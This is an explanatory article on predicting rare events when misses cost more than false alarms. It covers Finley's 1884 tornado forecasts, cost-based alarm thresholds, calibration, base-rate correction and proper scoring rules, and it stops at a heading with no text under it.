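# Rare-event prediction when training treats errors alike and missed events cost more than false alarms

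## Rare events, average losses and unequal costs

Rare-event prediction means estimating, case by case, whether something uncommon will happen, such as a tornado, a fraudulent card payment, a premature birth or an equipment failure. Statistical models now do much of this work. Training usually adjusts a model until its average error over past cases is small, and that average normally gives every error the same weight. For the people who act on the predictions, some errors are worse than others. A tornado that nobody forecast can kill people, while a false alarm causes some hours of worry and lost work. Meteorologists ran into this mismatch long before anyone trained a model, and their first dispute over it is still a good introduction because it can be explained with four numbers.

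### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of 1884 Sergeant John Park Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day he judged from the surface weather map whether conditions in each district were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next 8 hours (in May, sometimes 16). When he checked his forecasts, he counted "favourable" as a forecast of a tornado and "unfavourable" as a forecast of none. A tornado forecast was correct only if a funnel cloud passed clearly inside the district during the period. Finley published counts by month, which Murphy (1996) pools into one table in *The Finley Affair*, a history of the episode.

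| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 (hits) | 72 (false alarms) | 100 |
| Finley forecast none | 23 (misses) | 2,680 (correct negatives) | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

In Finley's forecasts, a tornado is the *event* and its absence is the *non-event*. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 51 out of 2,803, or 1.8%. A *miss* is an event that the forecaster did not predict, and a *false alarm* is a predicted event that did not occur. Finley was acting as a *classifier*, which is any rule, applied by a person or by software, that sorts each case into one of two classes.

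Finley measured success by the share of forecasts that turned out right, now usually called accuracy. His came to (28 + 2,680)/2,803, or 96.6%. Within weeks, a correspondent signing as "G." pointed out in *Science* that "an ignoramus in tornado studies can predict no tornadoes for a whole season" and still be right about 95% of the time. Beh (2024), in *Looking Into the i of the Storm*, suspects that G. was the geologist Grove Karl Gilbert, though no evidence confirms it. Gilbert published the exact figure that September. Forecasting "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

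So a man who studied the weather map made 95 errors, and a man who never looked at it would have made 51.

### What a miss has to cost

Accuracy is a poor measure of tornado forecasts because it counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each, while most people who live where tornadoes occur would consider a miss worse.

Let the *operational cost* be what misses and false alarms cost the people who act on the forecasts, and let the *cost ratio*, *r*, be the cost of one miss divided by the cost of one false alarm. With one false alarm as the unit of cost, Finley's season cost 23*r* + 72. The policy of never forecasting a tornado has no false alarms and 51 misses, so it costs 51*r*. Finley's forecasts are the cheaper ones when

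23*r* + 72 < 51*r*, that is, when *r* > 72/28 ≈ 2.6.

The 23 tornadoes that Finley missed don't affect the comparison, since a forecaster who never predicts a tornado would miss them too. The two differ only in the 28 tornadoes Finley caught and his 72 false alarms. Anyone who thinks a missed tornado is at least three times as bad as a false alarm should prefer Finley, despite his lower score.

A forecaster could also predict a tornado in every district every time, which would produce 2,752 false alarms and no misses. Finley's forecasts beat that policy only if 23*r* + 72 is less than 2,752, which means *r* must be below about 117.

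| Cost ratio *r* | Finley | Never a tornado | Always a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 51 | 2,752 |
| 10 | 302 | 510 | 2,752 |
| 100 | 2,372 | 5,100 | 2,752 |
| 200 | 4,672 | 10,200 | 2,752 |

The same 2,803 forecasts are the worse choice, the best choice or a dangerous one depending on how much more harm a missed tornado does than a false alarm, which Finley's table doesn't show.

How firm is the 2.6? Not very, as it rests on 28 hits. The monthly counts in Murphy's history give break-even points of about 6.2 for March and 1.3 for April. In the 8-hour forecasts for May, Finley had 8 hits against 2 false alarms and beat the ignoramus even on plain accuracy, 98.6% to 97.5%; in the 16-hour forecasts for the same month he had 3 hits against 19 false alarms, and the break-even point rises to 6.3. Finley also warned that his 800-odd reporting stations could not cover the territory, so some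 of the 72 false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. Any such case would lower the break-even point. (Unreported tornadoes on days when he forecast none change nothing, because they count as misses for him and for the ignoramus alike.)

The value of *r* is harder to settle, and no one in 1884 proposed a figure. False alarms could do harm too, by causing needless fear and by leading people to ignore later warnings. Finley wrote that one purpose of the Signal Corps's tornado work was to "allay any needless anxiety or fear" in the regions concerned. Still, the argument needs only a bound on *r*, and a bound of three or even six looks easy to meet when the event is a tornado. The usual view among forecasters supports this. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, quote Murphy's 1991 observation that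 forecasters of rare and severe events generally forecast more of them than occur, because they widely regard misses as the more serious error. Finley's 100 warnings for 51 tornadoes fit that pattern.

### Gilbert, Peirce and the price of an error

In 1884 Gilbert argued that Finley had treated forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. He first left out the 2,680 correct negatives and scored the hits as a share of all cases in which a tornado was either forecast or observed, which gave 28/(28 + 72 + 23), or 0.228. He then corrected for chance. If Finley had issued his 100 warnings at random, about 1.8 of them would have coincided with a tornado, so Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from the numerator and denominator and got 0.216. The comparison with chance also gives a fairer assessment of Finley. His 28 hits were about 15 times the number expected at random, which Ebert and Milne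 take as proof of real skill.

Gilbert's scores account for rarity, so a forecaster who never predicts a storm now scores zero. But they give misses and false alarms equal weight. If the 72 false alarms and 23 misses were swapped, both scores would stay the same, although the record would be far worse for anyone in the path of the storms.

The logician and philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce came closer that November. His score takes the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast and subtracts the share of tornado-free cases in which he raised a false alarm: 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.523. Always forecasting "never" scores zero, and so does always forecasting a tornado. Each miss lowers the score by 1/51 and each false alarm by 1/2,752, so one miss weighs as much as about 54 false alarms. Nobody chose that weighting; it arises because non-events were about 54 times as common as tornadoes. Ebert and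 Milne argue that Peirce's is the only skill score in the literature adequate for rare and severe events. That may be right for skill, which is what they set out to measure, but the score doesn't settle whether to act on the forecasts. Users with cost ratios of 2 and 50 would see the same 0.523 and ought to act differently.

For that decision Peirce had a second formula, the average profit per prediction. It is the profit from acting on a true case times the share of all predictions that are hits, minus the loss from acting on a false one times the share that are false alarms. Never acting yields zero. Murphy thinks the formula is quite possibly the first analytical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth, and Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, use the same quantity to judge medical tests. With Finley's numbers, the average profit is (28*P* − 72*L*)/2,803,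 where *P* is the profit on a hit and *L* the loss on a false alarm. It is positive when *P*/*L* exceeds 72/28, or about 2.6. This is the same break-even as before, but the formula counts a caught tornado as a gain instead of counting a missed one as a cost.

In 1890 Nichols, another contributor to the debate, stated the main idea in print. He wrote that whether a warning is wise depends on "not simply the likelihood of the event but its relative importance", so a probability too low for an ordinary weather forecast might well justify a tornado warning.

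### From a score to a training loss

Finley's percentage described forecasts he had already made, and there is no sign that he shaped his forecasts to raise it. The quickest way to raise it would have been to stop forecasting tornadoes. Training, by contrast, adjusts a model only to make one number small. If never predicting the event makes that number smallest, the model will tend towards never predicting it.

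That number is the *training loss*, normally an average over all *N* training cases:

loss = (1/*N*) × the sum over cases of ℓ(*y*, *p*).

Here *y* is 1 if the event occurred in a case and 0 if it did not, *p* is the probability that the model gave to the event, and ℓ is the penalty for that combination. Sorting the cases by class gives the same quantity in another form:

loss = π × (average penalty on events) + (1 − π) × (average penalty on non-events),

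where π is the base rate. At Finley's base rate the two weights are 0.018 and 0.982. Performance on the tornado-free cases would count 54 times as much as performance on the tornadoes. Weiss, in *Mining with Rarity*, a survey from 2004, made the same point about accuracy with a milder example: when the classes split 90 to 10, results on the common class count nine times as much.

A *symmetric loss*, as the term is used here, charges the same for a given error whichever class is the true one. Giving a probability of 0.3 to a tornado that came costs as much as giving 0.7 to a tornado that did not, and in symbols ℓ(1, *p*) = ℓ(0, 1 − *p*). (Research on training with noisy labels uses "symmetric loss" for something else, namely a loss whose penalties for a given prediction add up to a constant over all possible labels.)

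The effects described below arise because a symmetric loss leaves out *r*, not because it averages over cases. The operational cost per case is also an average: *r* times the number of misses, plus the number of false alarms, all divided by *N*. Districts without tornadoes outnumber those with them 54 to 1, so there are 54 times as many opportunities for a false alarm as for a miss, and each false alarm adds to the operational cost.

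Researchers still often ignore unequal costs when they evaluate their models. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that accuracy is the special case in which both kinds of error cost the same. They used a language model to record how 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine-learning conferences evaluated their classifiers. Accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, ICML and FAccT, with a share above 50%. At CHIL, a health conference, the most common measure was one of how well a model ranks its cases.

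Few of those researchers probably trained on accuracy directly. As Flores and colleagues note, practitioners generally train on squared error or log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome). Both are symmetric, but they are also *proper scoring rules*, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probability. So a symmetric training loss does not by itself make a model predict that rare events never happen. The problem may arise later, when the probability is used to decide whether to raise an alarm.

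### Wrong probabilities and wrong decisions

Most classifiers work in two steps. The model gives each case a probability, and a separate rule raises an alarm when the probability exceeds a *threshold*, *t*. If a classifier never raises an alarm, either step may be at fault, and Finley's numbers show how similar the two failures can look.

A model that had learned everything Finley knew would give a tornado probability of 28% to the 100 cases in which he forecast one and 0.9% to the other 2,703, matching how often tornadoes followed in each group. A model that had learned only the base rate would give 1.8% to every case. With a threshold of 50%, which amounts to betting on the likelier outcome, neither model would ever raise an alarm. Both would be right 98.2% of the time and miss all 51 tornadoes, so their four-cell tables would be identical.

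The two models perform differently once the threshold changes. At 10%, the informed model raises 100 alarms and catches 28 tornadoes, without retraining. For users with a cost ratio of 10, that reduces the season's total cost from 510 to 302. The uninformed model still raises no alarms at 10%, and at 1% it raises one for all 2,803 cases. No threshold makes it useful, because it gives every case the same probability.

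*Calibration* means that the event occurs in a fraction *p* of the cases given probability *p*. *Discrimination* is how well the predictions separate cases where the event occurs from cases where it does not. Both imaginary models are calibrated, but only the informed one discriminates. The 1.8% is correct on average but wrong for any district where the map showed trouble.

A model can also rank cases well but give them probabilities that are too high or too low. Suppose it picks out Finley's 100 cases but gives them a probability of 2.8% instead of 28%. A threshold of 2% would still trigger alarms for them, although the probabilities would remain wrong. Flores and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that choosing the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. Wrong probabilities and wrong thresholds are therefore harder to tell apart in practice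 than in theory. A clearer test is whether any threshold would give useful alarms.

Older reports of failure often do not allow that test. Weiss wrote that with extremely skewed classes many practitioners found their classifiers caught none of the rare cases, and took this as a sign that accuracy is a poor measure for the rare class. The same survey mentions that cases were usually labelled using a threshold of about 50%, and it treats a sheer shortage of rare examples as a separate problem. Each of these causes would produce a catch rate of zero. Without the model's probabilities, nobody can tell from its alarms alone whether it needs more examples of the event, a different training procedure, or just a lower threshold.

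## How a probability becomes an alarm

If the probabilities can be trusted, the right threshold depends only on the cost ratio. Most later work cites the derivation in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). It starts from a table of four costs, shown here with the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

| | Event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 0 | 1 |
| No alarm | *r* | 0 |

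Take a case with event probability *p*. An alarm will be false with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Raising no alarm costs *r* with probability *p*, or *rp* on average. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

1 − *p* < *rp*, that is, when *p* > 1/(1 + *r*) = *t*.

A cost ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, and a cost ratio of 999 gives 0.1%. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio. The base rate affects *p*, since a rare event seldom has a high probability, but it doesn't change the threshold.

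Setting *t* = 0.5 gives *r* = 1, so anyone who lets software pick the more likely class is treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, perhaps without having thought about it. This seems to be common. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) looked at 53 papers that used the same medical image datasets as they did. Roughly three quarters reported no rule for turning scores into decisions, and Godau and colleagues take this to mean that the most likely class was chosen.

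### When correct decisions cost something too

The zeros in the table are a simplification. Elkan's general formula allows any four costs:

*t* = (false alarm − correct negative) / [(false alarm − correct negative) + (miss − hit)],

where each name stands for the cost of that outcome. The simple formula still holds if *r* is (miss − hit)/(false alarm − correct negative), the extra cost of a wrong decision when the event occurs divided by the extra cost of a wrong decision when it does not.

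Weather warnings are an old example. In a model that Flores and colleagues trace to the meteorologist Ångström in 1922, protection costs *C* whether or not the event occurs, and an unprotected event costs *L*. The general formula then reduces to *t* = *C*/*L*. If covering an orchard costs 1 and frost on uncovered trees costs 20, the grower should cover the trees whenever the probability of frost is above 5%. Leaving out the cost of covering the trees when frost does occur would lower the threshold only slightly, to 1/21, or about 4.8%. If the frost loss were only 2, the same omission would lower the threshold from 50% to 33%.

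According to Elkan, in a sensible cost table a false alarm costs more than a correct negative, and a miss costs more than a hit. If the first condition fails but the second holds, the best policy is to raise an alarm every time, so no model is needed. Multiplying all four costs by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, does not change any decision.

Mistakes in the cost table are a more likely source of trouble. Elkan criticises the table supplied with a dataset of German loan applicants, where the event is a default and the "alarm" is a refusal. The table assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a defaulter, 1 to refusing an applicant who would have repaid, and 0 otherwise. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. A bank with one applicant for each of the four outcomes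 ends up 4 poorer, while a bank with four applicants who all receive loans and repay them ends up 4 richer. The difference is 8, but the costs in the table give a difference of 6.

The faulty table gives the wrong totals but the right threshold. A corrected table (0 for either refusal, 5 for a default, −1 for a repaid loan) also gives *t* = 1/6, because the formula uses only the difference in cost between lending and refusing for each type of customer. Counting the same loss twice does change the threshold. If the bank records a loss of 5 for every default it misses and also a saving of 5 for every default it catches, the threshold falls to 1/11.

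The alarm threshold depends on the costs assigned to each error. SLDS LMU's lecture slides, *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, assign a cost of 1,000 to lending to a defaulter and 10 to refusing a good customer, so the threshold for refusing a loan is a default probability of 1/101.

### A calibrated model that never raises an alarm

Suppose a model sorts 100,000 cases into three groups and gives each group the right probability. Of these cases, 1,000 are events, so the base rate is 1%, and the cost ratio is 50.

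| Cases | Event probability | Events | Cost per case with an alarm | Cost per case without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 0.2% | 180 | 0.998 | 0.10 |
| 9,000 | 4% | 360 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 46% | 460 | 0.54 | 23.00 |

No group has a predicted probability of 50% or more, so at a threshold of 0.5 the model never raises an alarm. It is right in 99% of cases but misses all 1,000 events, for a total cost of 50 × 1,000 = 50,000. At *t* = 1/51, or about 2%, the same model raises alarms for the two highest-risk groups. Of these 10,000 alarms, 820 are correct and 9,180 are false. The model misses the other 180 events, so the total cost is 50 × 180 + 9,180 = 18,180.

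| Groups with an alarm | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (*t* = 0.5) | 1,000 | 0 | 99.0% | 50,000 |
| 46% only | 540 | 540 | 98.9% | 27,540 |
| 46% and 4% (*t* = 1/51) | 180 | 9,180 | 90.6% | 18,180 |
| All | 0 | 99,000 | 1.0% | 99,000 |

Accuracy falls by more than eight points, but the cost falls by almost two thirds. The model is unchanged, and retraining could not have improved its probabilities for these groups because they were already exact. The avoidable cost came from how those probabilities were turned into decisions.

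A model that always predicted the base rate, like the uninformed one in the tornado example, would have a cost of 50,000 at either threshold. The better model therefore lowers the cost by 31,820 at a threshold of 1/51 but doesn't lower it at 0.5. Only a model that separates events from non-events more finely could reduce the 18,180 that remains at 1/51.

Raising an alarm for the upper two groups but not the lowest is the best policy for any cost ratio *r* between 24 and 499, not just 50. The wide range helps because people rarely know the cost of a miss to within a factor of two. But the policy produces about 11 false alarms for every event it catches. Anyone who finds that intolerable either has a cost ratio below 50 or has costs that the table leaves out, such as people learning to ignore the alarms.

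Language models can also go wrong at either step. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a model states a probability from some evidence. In a fresh context, it then gets the same evidence with a decision problem and reports a probability and an action. If the two probabilities differ, its stated belief has shifted. If the action doesn't follow from the second probability and the threshold, the model has misapplied the costs. Base models fail even in this simple setting.

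### How good the probabilities have to be

A correct threshold doesn't help if the model's errors put probabilities on the wrong side of it. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening with *r* = 2, so *t* = 1/3. A patient with a true probability of 40% should get an alarm. An overconfident model that cubes the odds, pushing probabilities towards 0 or 1, gives this patient 22.9%, so there is still no alarm after the threshold is lowered from 1/2 to 1/3.

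The same distortion would lower the three-group model's 46% prediction to 38%, still far above the alarm threshold of 1/51, but it would lower the 4% prediction to less than 0.01%. The middle group would then get no alarms, and the cost would rise from 18,180 to 27,540, even though the model would still rank every case correctly.

Errors far from the threshold don't do this harm. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) places the need for calibration at the point where the two actions have equal expected costs. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that a model may be badly wrong elsewhere and still support the best decisions at one threshold. A model that gave the three groups 0.01%, 10% and 90% would be poorly calibrated, but at *r* = 50 it would trigger exactly the right alarms. At *r* = 15, the threshold is 6.25%, which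 lies between the middle group's true rate of 4% and its predicted 10%, so users would act on 9,000 alarms that cost more than they save.

The harm from miscalibration therefore depends on the decision. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a way to measure it for a given decision, as the payoff people lose by trusting the predictions as they stand. The overconfident version of the three-group model increases the loss by 9,360 for users with *r* = 50. It adds no loss for users with *r* = 10, because only the top group warrants an alarm at that ratio and it still gets one.

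Elkan recommends training on the data as they are, then using the costs to set the threshold. Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra (2010) prove in *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* that, with log loss and enough data, this approach minimizes expected cost for every cost ratio if the model is flexible enough to represent the true probabilities. When the costs change, the threshold can be moved without retraining the model.

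If the model is too simple for that, moving the threshold may not be enough. Dmochowski and his co-authors give an example with two features in which the best boundary is curved but the classifier can only draw a straight line. The straight line with the lowest cost tilts as the cost ratio changes, and the lines for the two extreme ratios are at right angles. Changing the threshold shifts a line without tilting it. In such a case the model should depend on the costs, which is one argument for class weighting (multiplying the loss on one class by a constant during training).

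### Costs that differ from case to case

Missing a fraudulent payment of €1,000 costs more than missing one of €10. The derivation above applies to one case at a time, so it still holds when costs vary between cases. Each case gets its own cost ratio and threshold, as Petrides and Verbeke set out in *Misclassification Cost-sensitive Ensemble Learning* (2020).

Probabl's tutorial *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* uses real data on 284,807 card payments made over two days, of which 492 were fraudulent. It assumes that accepting a fraudulent payment costs its amount plus €20, refusing a legitimate one costs €10, and accepting a legitimate one earns 2% of its amount. Elkan's formula then gives a threshold for refusing a payment of about 33% for the smallest payments, 9% at €100 and 3% at €1,000.

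On the half of the data kept for testing, the profits were as follows.

| Policy | Profit |
|---|---|
| Accept every payment | €216,525 |
| Model, threshold 0.5 | €235,235 |
| Model, a threshold for each payment | €237,032 |
| Model, one threshold tuned for profit (3%) | €238,123 |
| Recalibrated model, a threshold for each payment | €238,588 |
| Perfect foresight | €251,032 |

The ranking of the three policies with adjusted thresholds means little, because the test half contains only 246 frauds and Probabl used a single split. The threshold of 0.5 did notably well. It captured none of the available profit in the three-group example, but here it captured 54% of the profit available beyond accepting everything, compared with 64% for the best alternative.

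The two results are compatible because lowering a threshold changes the decision only for cases whose probability lies between the new threshold and the old one. In the three-group example, all the cases worth an alarm fell in that range. In the card data, the model evidently gave many frauds a probability above 50%, so a bad threshold did limited damage. Counting the cases in that range can help show whether the threshold is to blame for a disappointing result.

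Not every error has a cost in money. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) derives costs from disagreement among the people who labelled the data. If ten people agree that a comment is toxic, misjudging it costs about seven times as much as misjudging a comment on which they split six to four. One model for toxic comments had an error rate of 5.3%, but its errors made up only 1.8% of the total possible cost, because most of them were on comments that divided the labellers. These costs help in evaluating a model, but they can't directly set the threshold for a new comment, because nobody has labelled it yet.

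### A fixed number of alarms

So far each alarm has been a separate decision. Often it isn't: a team of inspectors can visit 50 sites a week, and a hospital has only so many intensive-care beds. Suppose exactly *K* alarms are possible, there are *E* events, and *H* of the alarms are hits. The misses number *E* − *H* and the false alarms *K* − *H*, so the cost is

*r*(*E* − *H*) + (*K* − *H*) = *rE* + *K* − (*r* + 1)*H*.

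Only *H* depends on which cases get the alarms. Each additional hit lowers the cost by *r* + 1, so the best policy at any cost ratio is to raise alarms for the *K* cases with the highest probabilities. Flores and colleagues use this argument to show that, under a fixed quota, ranking models by cost is the same as ranking them by hits. Calibration no longer matters as long as the order is right, so the overconfident model that failed at a threshold of 1/51 would do as well as the calibrated one.

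With a quota of 5,000 alarms, the three-group model would flag the whole top group and 4,000 cases from the middle one. It would catch 620 events at a total cost of 23,380. The cost ratio still matters when deciding whether to enlarge the quota. One more alarm in the middle group prevents an expected loss of 2 and adds an expected false-alarm cost of 0.96, so extra capacity is worth adding if it costs less than 1.04 per alarm.

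When a quota is only a maximum, the threshold still applies. If the inspectors had time for 20,000 visits and used them all, the second 10,000 would go to cases with a probability of 0.2%, where an alarm costs ten times as much on average as staying silent. Ranking alone is enough only when more cases are worth an alarm than the quota allows.

Unequal costs also change which cases should come first. *To do or not to do* (2021) proposes a cost-sensitive ranking for when resources are too limited to act on every case above the cost-optimal threshold. With Probabl's figures, refusing a €1,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud saves €22.50 on average, and refusing a €20 payment with a 60% chance saves €19.84. A bank with time to stop only one should stop the €1,000 payment, even though it is less likely to be fraudulent. *A new perspective on classification* (2022) points out that the usual cost-sensitive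 methods do not account for limited capacity when fitting a model, even in fields such as fraud detection, where researchers have long known about the limit.

### When the base rate changes after training

Developers often train medical models on data with a larger share of sick patients than the population the models will be used on. The predicted probabilities then need to change to match the lower base rate, but the alarm threshold can stay the same because it depends only on how much worse a missed event is than a false alarm.

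Bayes' rule gives the correction. The odds of an event, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal the odds implied by the base rate multiplied by a factor that measures how much more typical the case's features are of events than of non-events. If only the base rate changes, from π to π′, and events and non-events each look as they did before, that factor stays the same. So

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

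Elkan proves an equivalent formula, and Flores and colleagues, in the clinical paper, write it as a multiplication of odds.

Suppose the three-group model goes to a place where the base rate is 0.1% instead of 1%. All odds shrink by a factor of about ten. The top group's probability falls from 46% to 7.8% and the middle group's from 4% to 0.4%, so at *r* = 50 only the top group still deserves an alarm. In another 100,000 cases, with 100 events, the costs would be:

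| Policy at a base rate of 0.1% | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probabilities, *t* = 1/51 | 18 | 9,263 | 10,163 |
| No alarms | 100 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Corrected probabilities, *t* = 1/51 | 54 | 545 | 3,245 |

Without the correction, using the model costs twice as much as having no model. Applying the same factor to the threshold instead of the probabilities produces the same alarms, with the threshold rising from 2% to about 17%.

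Godau and colleagues tested the effect of such changes on 30 medical image tasks. They calibrated their networks on balanced data and then made one class up to ten times as common as another. Calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the development data did not transfer to the new data. Temperature scaling, a popular recalibration method that divides all of a network's raw scores by one number, was not enough because it cannot shift the scores towards one class. Adding a shift and reweighting the calibration data to the new base rates solved the problem and cut the expected cost by 25% on average. The experiment weighted all errors equally, so it doesn't show how large the reduction would be at a cost ratio of 50.

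The correction requires an estimate of the new base rate, which may come from medical records or surveys. Otherwise, a standard algorithm can estimate it from unlabelled cases. The algorithm starts with a guess, corrects the model's probabilities using that guess, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the estimate stabilises. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) warns that if the model is miscalibrated, the estimate may not approach the true rate, however many cases there are. Rescaling also cannot raise a probability of exactly zero.

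The correction also assumes that the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. In weather forecasting, today's atmosphere produces tomorrow's storm, so the features cause the outcome. If a season has more tornadoes because dangerous weather patterns are more common, the probability of a tornado given a particular pattern is unchanged, and the model already gives high probabilities more often. Multiplying its odds by the ratio of the base rates would count the increase in dangerous patterns twice.

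## The cost ratio hidden in each loss and score

Most models are trained before anyone chooses a cost ratio, *r*. Although *r* does not appear in any of their formulas, log loss and the Brier score (the squared error of the probability) are averages of operational cost over every possible value of *r*, and accuracy is the operational cost at a single value. These scores weight the cost ratios differently, so two models can be nearly equal on one score while one model costs a particular user 50% more than the other.

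### Adding up the costs of many users

People who use the same forecasts may have different cost ratios. If we scale each user's two costs to add up to 1, a false alarm costs *c* and a miss costs 1 − *c*. The cost ratio is then *r* = (1 − *c*)/*c*, and the probability above which the user raises an alarm, 1/(1 + *r*), equals *c*. For example, a user with *r* = 50 has *c* = 1/51.

Now take one case to which the model gives probability *p*. If the event doesn't happen, every user with *c* below *p* has raised a false alarm and pays *c*. If it does happen, every user with *c* above *p* has missed it and pays 1 − *c*. When the users are spread evenly between *c* = 0 and *c* = 1, their average cost is

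no event: ∫₀ᵖ *c* d*c* = *p*²/2

event: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) d*c* = (1 − *p*)²/2.

These two average costs are half the Brier score's terms for events and non-events, so the Brier score is twice the average cost to users whose decision thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

Log loss comes from the same sum if the user at *c* counts with weight 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)):

no event: ∫₀ᵖ d*c*/(1 − *c*) = −ln(1 − *p*)

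event: ∫ₚ¹ d*c*/*c* = −ln *p*.

The factor of two does not change which model scores better, but it matters when converting a Brier score into costs, and published accounts disagree about it. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, equate half the Brier score with the even average. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) gives the Brier score a weight of 2 at every threshold, which is equivalent. Flores and colleagues omit the 2 from their main theorem, though the proof in their appendix yields it.

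### Why every proper scoring rule has this form

Any choice of weights produces a proper scoring rule. For any user's *c*, acting on the true probability gives the lowest expected cost, so reporting a false probability cannot lower the expected value of any weighted sum of these costs.

The converse is less obvious: every proper scoring rule comes from some set of weights. For smooth rules the argument takes a few lines. Let *A*(*q*) be the penalty for reporting *q* when the event happens, and *B*(*q*) the penalty when it doesn't. If the true probability is *p*, the expected penalty is *pA*(*q*) + (1 − *p*)*B*(*q*). For the honest report *q* = *p* to be the best one, the slope there must be zero, which means

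−*A*′(*p*)/(1 − *p*) = *B*′(*p*)/*p*.

We call this common value *w*(*p*). Integrating gives *A*(*p*) = ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*)*w*(*c*) d*c* and *B*(*p*) = ∫₀ᵖ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c*, apart from constants that don't affect any comparison. These are the miss and false-alarm costs from before, with *w*(*c*) weighting the user at *c*. For the Brier score, *A*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)², so −*A*′(*p*) = 2(1 − *p*) and *w* = 2.

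The result goes back to Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966). In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, they wanted to score exams so that students would do best by stating how sure they really were. Leonard Savage extended the result in 1971. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, proved the general version and connected it to two-way decisions. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, applied it to machine learning, using the weights to explain how common training losses behave.

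It also answers a question for some philosophers, who wanted to measure how accurate a belief is and found infinitely many proper scoring rules to choose from. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the right rule depends on the decisions a person expects to face. Someone who is 30% confident of rain may later have to decide whether to take an umbrella, go for a long walk or place a bet, and the scoring rule should reflect how likely and how important such decisions are. On this view no rule is correct for everybody, and a person who picks one out of habit accepts someone else's guess about which decisions will come up and how much they will matter.

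### Where the weight falls

Several familiar measures belong to one family, whose weights are proportional to *c*^(α−1) × (1 − *c*)^(α−1). A larger α puts more of the weight near *c* = ½, where a miss and a false alarm cost the same.

| Measure | α | Weight at *r* = 50, relative to *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boosting loss | −½ | 47 |
| Log loss | 0 | 13 |
| Brier score | 1 | 1 |
| Default H measure | 2 | 0.08 |
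| Accuracy | → ∞ | 0 |

(Boosting loss is the penalty implicit in boosting, a method that adds up many small models. The H measure comes up again below.)

All five weight functions are symmetric around *c* = ½, which makes the losses symmetric in the sense used earlier. They give a user with a cost ratio of 50 the same weight as one with a cost ratio of 1/50, who would much rather miss an event than raise a false alarm. The Brier score's weighting is odd for tornado forecasts, because half the weight goes to users who mind false alarms more than misses, and only a fiftieth goes to users with a cost ratio above 49.

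Log loss has the same symmetry, but it spreads its weight evenly over the logarithm of *r*, so cost ratios from 1 to 10 get as much weight as those from 10 to 100 or from 100 to 1,000. A symmetric loss can therefore still give substantial weight to people for whom a miss costs far more than a false alarm.

Whether users are spread evenly over cost ratios also depends on the scale, so no spread is a neutral way to represent not knowing the ratio. Making the two costs add up to 1 has a natural reading in the cost–loss model of weather warnings, where an unprotected event does the same damage to everyone and the cost of protection varies. Spreading users evenly over *r* itself, with the cost of a false alarm as the unit, would produce a different score.

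The weights should not affect training when a model can learn the true probabilities, because log loss and the Brier score both reach their minimum at those probabilities. The weights matter when the model can't match the true probabilities, since they determine which errors are penalized least. Buja and colleagues expect the choice of rule to matter most for simple models, such as linear ones. They suggest that boosting works well despite its lopsided loss because it builds very flexible models.

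### Accuracy and absolute error

Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 puts all the weight on *c* = ½, so it measures performance only for a user with *r* = 1, for whom both errors cost the same. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) disagree with the common view that accuracy fails on rare events because they are rare. They seem right, because predicting only the common class deserves no penalty in itself and may be the best policy when the two costs are equal.

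Unlike the Brier score, absolute error, |*y* − *p*|, isn't a proper scoring rule. When the true probability is below 50%, a forecast of zero has the lowest expected absolute error. Buja and colleagues show that the square is the only power of the error that gives a proper score.

The three-group model from the last section (90,000 cases at 0.2%, 9,000 at 4% and 1,000 at 46%) has exactly the right probabilities, and its mean absolute error is 0.0155. A model that assigns zero probability to all 100,000 cases has a lower error, 0.0100. Training on absolute error would therefore push a model away from the right probabilities and towards never predicting the event. Training on squared error or log loss does not have this effect.

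### Losing the 4% group

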